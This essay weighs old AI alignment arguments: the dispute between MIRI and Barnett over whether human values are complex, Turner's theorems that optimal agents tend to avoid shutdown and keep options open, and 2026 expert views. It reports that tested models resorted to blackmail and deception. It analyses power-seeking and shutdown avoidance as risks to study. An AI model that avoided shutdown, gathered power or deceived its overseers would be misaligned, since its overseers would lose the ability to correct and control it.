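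In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* saying that people were misrepresenting it. He wrote that its example isn't about an AI, and that the essay concerns the complexity of human values, which affects what one has to get an AI to want, not what it could understand. He is right that the essay never claims a superintelligence would fail to understand us, and its statement that a safe genie must "share" our values fits his reading. But the story illustrates a badly specified goal, not the gap between understanding and motives, because the Outcome Pump has neither. An early reader, quinesie, took the story to be about a device that can't understand what you really want, and saw an analogy with an AI programmed to maximise something simple.

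The texts don't support the popular accusation that MIRI expected AI to misunderstand human values forever, and Barnett explicitly rejected that accusation. They also don't support the claim that MIRI thought the only difficulty was making an AI care about those values.

There is less evidence on timing. Barnett suspects that MIRI expected machines to understand language only just before they became dangerous, too late for this to be useful. In 2010 someone wrote that controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence, and Yudkowsky replied, "Well said." Others pointed out that the remark was about how quickly AI would advance after learning language, not about alignment. Still, Bensinger has said that he and Yudkowsky did not predict that AI would be so good at language so early, and that this changed some of their models of AI.

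### What each side has conceded

Yudkowsky said the possible central role of language models was a small update in favour of success, but the opacity of deep learning was a "huge" update against it. Bensinger thought, in retrospect, that MIRI should have been more explicit about the importance of inner alignment. He didn't accept that MIRI had ever considered Barnett's kind of function an important part of the problem, but said he now better understood why Barnett distinguished it from language ability.

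Barnett agreed that inner alignment was unsolved and allowed that human values might be fragile, in the sense that leaving one out, such as the objection to murder, could be catastrophic. A year later, he stood by the content of his post but thought he had worded it carelessly. He then restated his main point as a claim about behaviour, that language models usually carry out instructions as the user meant them and don't pursue a literal goal to an extreme. That claim is easier to check than the original, but he acknowledged that the two aren't identical. A grader should therefore date and quote the critic's claims as well as the author's.

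Neither side's concessions show that human values are simple. One commenter reasoned that if human values come from evolution, as Yudkowsky had argued, they can't be more complicated than the human genome. The commenter put GPT-4 at about 1,000 times the size of the genome, so it has room for those values, whereas it would be surprising if a model much smaller than the genome represented them accurately. Barnett said the simplicity of values had not been his main point.

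### How people argue about it in 2026

Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, he says that training on human text produces a system that "understands human values fairly innately now". David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, and thinks current models are more aligned than he expected.

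Others in the article accept much of this but still think the hard part lies ahead. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, says that researchers are working "on easy mode" because models aren't yet really superhuman. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expects many methods to start failing once models are far beyond human ability. Models have also resorted to blackmail and deception in tests designed to bring out bad behaviour, so an AI that can tell right from wrong in conversation can evidently still behave badly.

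*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) takes a position between these. Its author has become less worried over the last half-decade, mainly because of the properties of language models and progress in aligning them, but guesses that the work is only 10–20% done and probably won't be finished in time. The post measures progress against a list of dangers that Yudkowsky published in 2022. Checking an opponent's list item by item is a good habit, because it keeps readers from treating one encouraging development as an answer to every item.

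Some people now question whether a safe AI needs human values. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that an AI's motivations only have to produce safe behaviour on the dangerous inputs it actually meets. If so, the complexity of human values may be real but much less relevant. Yudkowsky had made a related but more pessimistic point. He wrote that the properties worth giving an AI first, such as low impact and soft optimisation, are not ordinary human values and so are not in its training data. A commenter answered that they are in the data, because people write about them.

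### Turner's power-seeking theorems

Alexander Turner's work on power-seeking is a different case, because people mostly agree about what he claimed, and he later changed his mind about the work's relevance.

Many people had argued informally that an AI with almost any goal would try to stay switched on and gather resources, since these help with most goals. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Turner and his co-authors gave a mathematical version of this argument. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and an optimal policy earns the most reward possible.

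Suppose a robot is at a junction. If it goes left, somebody switches it off for good. If it goes right, it can enter any of three rooms and stay there. Each of these four final states gives a fixed reward at every step, and the robot's only goal is to maximize its average reward in the long run. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four states. Going left is best only in the 6 where being switched off gives a reward of 4. In the other 18, the robot does best by going right and staying on. With a hundred rooms, going right would be best in about 99% of cases.

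The theorems generalise this counting argument. Whenever a reward function makes the choice with fewer options optimal, one can swap its rewards around to get others that make the choice with more options optimal. So if the environment has the right kind of symmetry, most reward functions favour keeping options open. The paper also defines the power available in a state $s$ as

$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\big],$$

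where $R$ is a reward function drawn from some distribution, $V^*_R(s)$ is the most reward the agent can collect from $s$ onwards, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, says how much it values later rewards. In effect, this measures how well the agent could do on average if it didn't yet know its goal. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the power of being switched off is 1/2, while the power of being in the corridor is 3/4.

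Drawing conclusions about real AI systems from this result also requires assuming, without support from the proof, that training produces something close to an optimal policy for some reward function and that this function resembles a typical one from the whole collection. The word "most" in the result refers to reward functions, not to the networks that developers are likely to end up with. Developers who reward a robot for accepting shutdown are not choosing from the 24 assignments at random.

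Turner came to think that the theorems have very little bearing on trained systems. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, he argued that people misunderstand what reward does in training, which is to strengthen whatever computations led to it. This doesn't necessarily produce an agent that wants reward or tries to maximise it. If he is right, there is no reason to expect a trained network to behave like the optimal policy for its reward function, and a theorem about optimal policies mostly describes systems that nobody builds.

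Turner had already tried to drop the assumption of optimality. In a follow-up paper, he and Prasad Tadepalli proved similar results for a much broader class of decision-makers, those that can be redirected towards different outcomes by changing some parameter. This assumption is weaker, but the result is still about most settings of the parameter, so one needs a further argument about which settings training will produce.

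Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár offered such an argument in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They assume that an agent learns some goal consistent with its training rewards, then meets a new situation in which it can avoid shutdown. The training rewards do not determine how much it values outcomes it never encountered, so the counting argument applies again to those outcomes, and the agent is likely to avoid shutdown. This is a real defence of the conclusion, but it still assumes that the agent pursues a learned goal, and it depends on how goals generalise. If a robot that learned to accept shutdown in one building tends to accept it in the next, the values it assigns to outcomes in the second building cannot be treated as random. Experiments could help to settle whether goals generalise in this way.

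So Turner's withdrawal doesn't show that trained systems won't seek power. It removes his support for one route to the conclusion that they will.

### Why one label is not enough

Someone who had to mark each argument as "held up" or "failed" could defend either label for both. The premises fared quite differently:

| Premise | Status |
|---|---|
| No short rule captures what people value | Held up, since systems that judge values well learned them from vast amounts of text |
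| Nobody will have a usable judge of values before AI becomes dangerous | Looks wrong for everyday questions, untested for unfamiliar or superhuman ones |
| A machine can understand values without acting on them | Held up as a possibility, but people dispute how large the gap is in trained systems |
| A powerful machine with a slightly wrong goal will do great harm | Untested at superhuman ability |
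| In suitable environments, most reward functions favour keeping options open | Proved |
| Trained systems behave like optimal policies | Turner no longer relies on it |
| Learned goals resemble a random draw | Disputed, with a narrower version in Krakovna and Kramár's paper |

A single label would mislead readers in different ways. If the complexity argument is marked "failed", a developer may think a short list of rules is now enough. If it is marked "held up", a reader may not realise that a language model can judge everyday outcomes well enough to be useful in training. A mathematician who sees Turner's work marked "failed" might look for an error in the proof, while a policymaker who sees it marked "held up" might cite it as evidence about chatbots.

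### Who should do the grading?

Authors know best what they meant, but they are poor judges of whether their text conveys it. Someone on MIRI's side wished that all the old conversations were archived in one place, so that he could show how often he had distinguished prediction from preference. They aren't, and memory does little to settle what someone meant, as the dispute over MIRI's past plans also showed. In LessWrong's annual review, a reviewer of Barnett's post argued that someone who read the old essays in 2024 knows their contents better than someone who read them in 2008. That is probably true of the wording, but a recent reader can miss what a phrase meant to people at the time.

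Critics of an old argument shouldn't have the last word on it either. Barnett has changed his formulation and has since acquired a stake in the wider debate. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, published on the website of their company, Mechanize, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) wrote that critics say their work will destroy the world. MIRI has a stake too, since it asks donors for money on the ground that alignment is very hard. Barnett and colleagues also complain that the AI safety community has no single text or standard argument to respond to. Quoting a particular passage at the start deals with at least part of that complaint, because one then grades the passage rather than the community.

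The best grader is probably someone who took no part in the original dispute and has no strong public position on the answer. The grader should ask the author and the critic each to approve a short statement of their own position, but not the verdict. If the two still disagree about what an old passage claimed, and the wording allows both readings, the grader can assess both. For example, on Barnett's reading, Soares's broom story expressed a worry about literal-minded machines, which doesn't fit current language models well. One defender thought such examples showed how hard it is to define even a small task so that maximising it has no serious side effects, and on that reading the worry is still open.

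An author's current view matters less when the argument is a proof, because any competent mathematician can check it. Turner's change of mind deserves some weight because it devalued his own work, but anyone judging the argument still has to examine his reasons and those of Krakovna and Kramár.

Alignment arguments would be easier to judge later if people attached predictions to them now. When Barnett asked Soares for a prediction, Soares said he did not expect an upcoming model, if trained only on data up to 1990, to come up with anything like Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* when asked what superintelligent machines should do. He thought this only tangentially tested the ability he had in mind. Vojta Kovarik, a commenter, said he would become more optimistic if developers could make language models impossible to jailbreak without separate filters on their inputs or outputs.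 Both statements are dated and specific enough that a stranger could check them in ten years without asking Soares or Kovarik what they meant.
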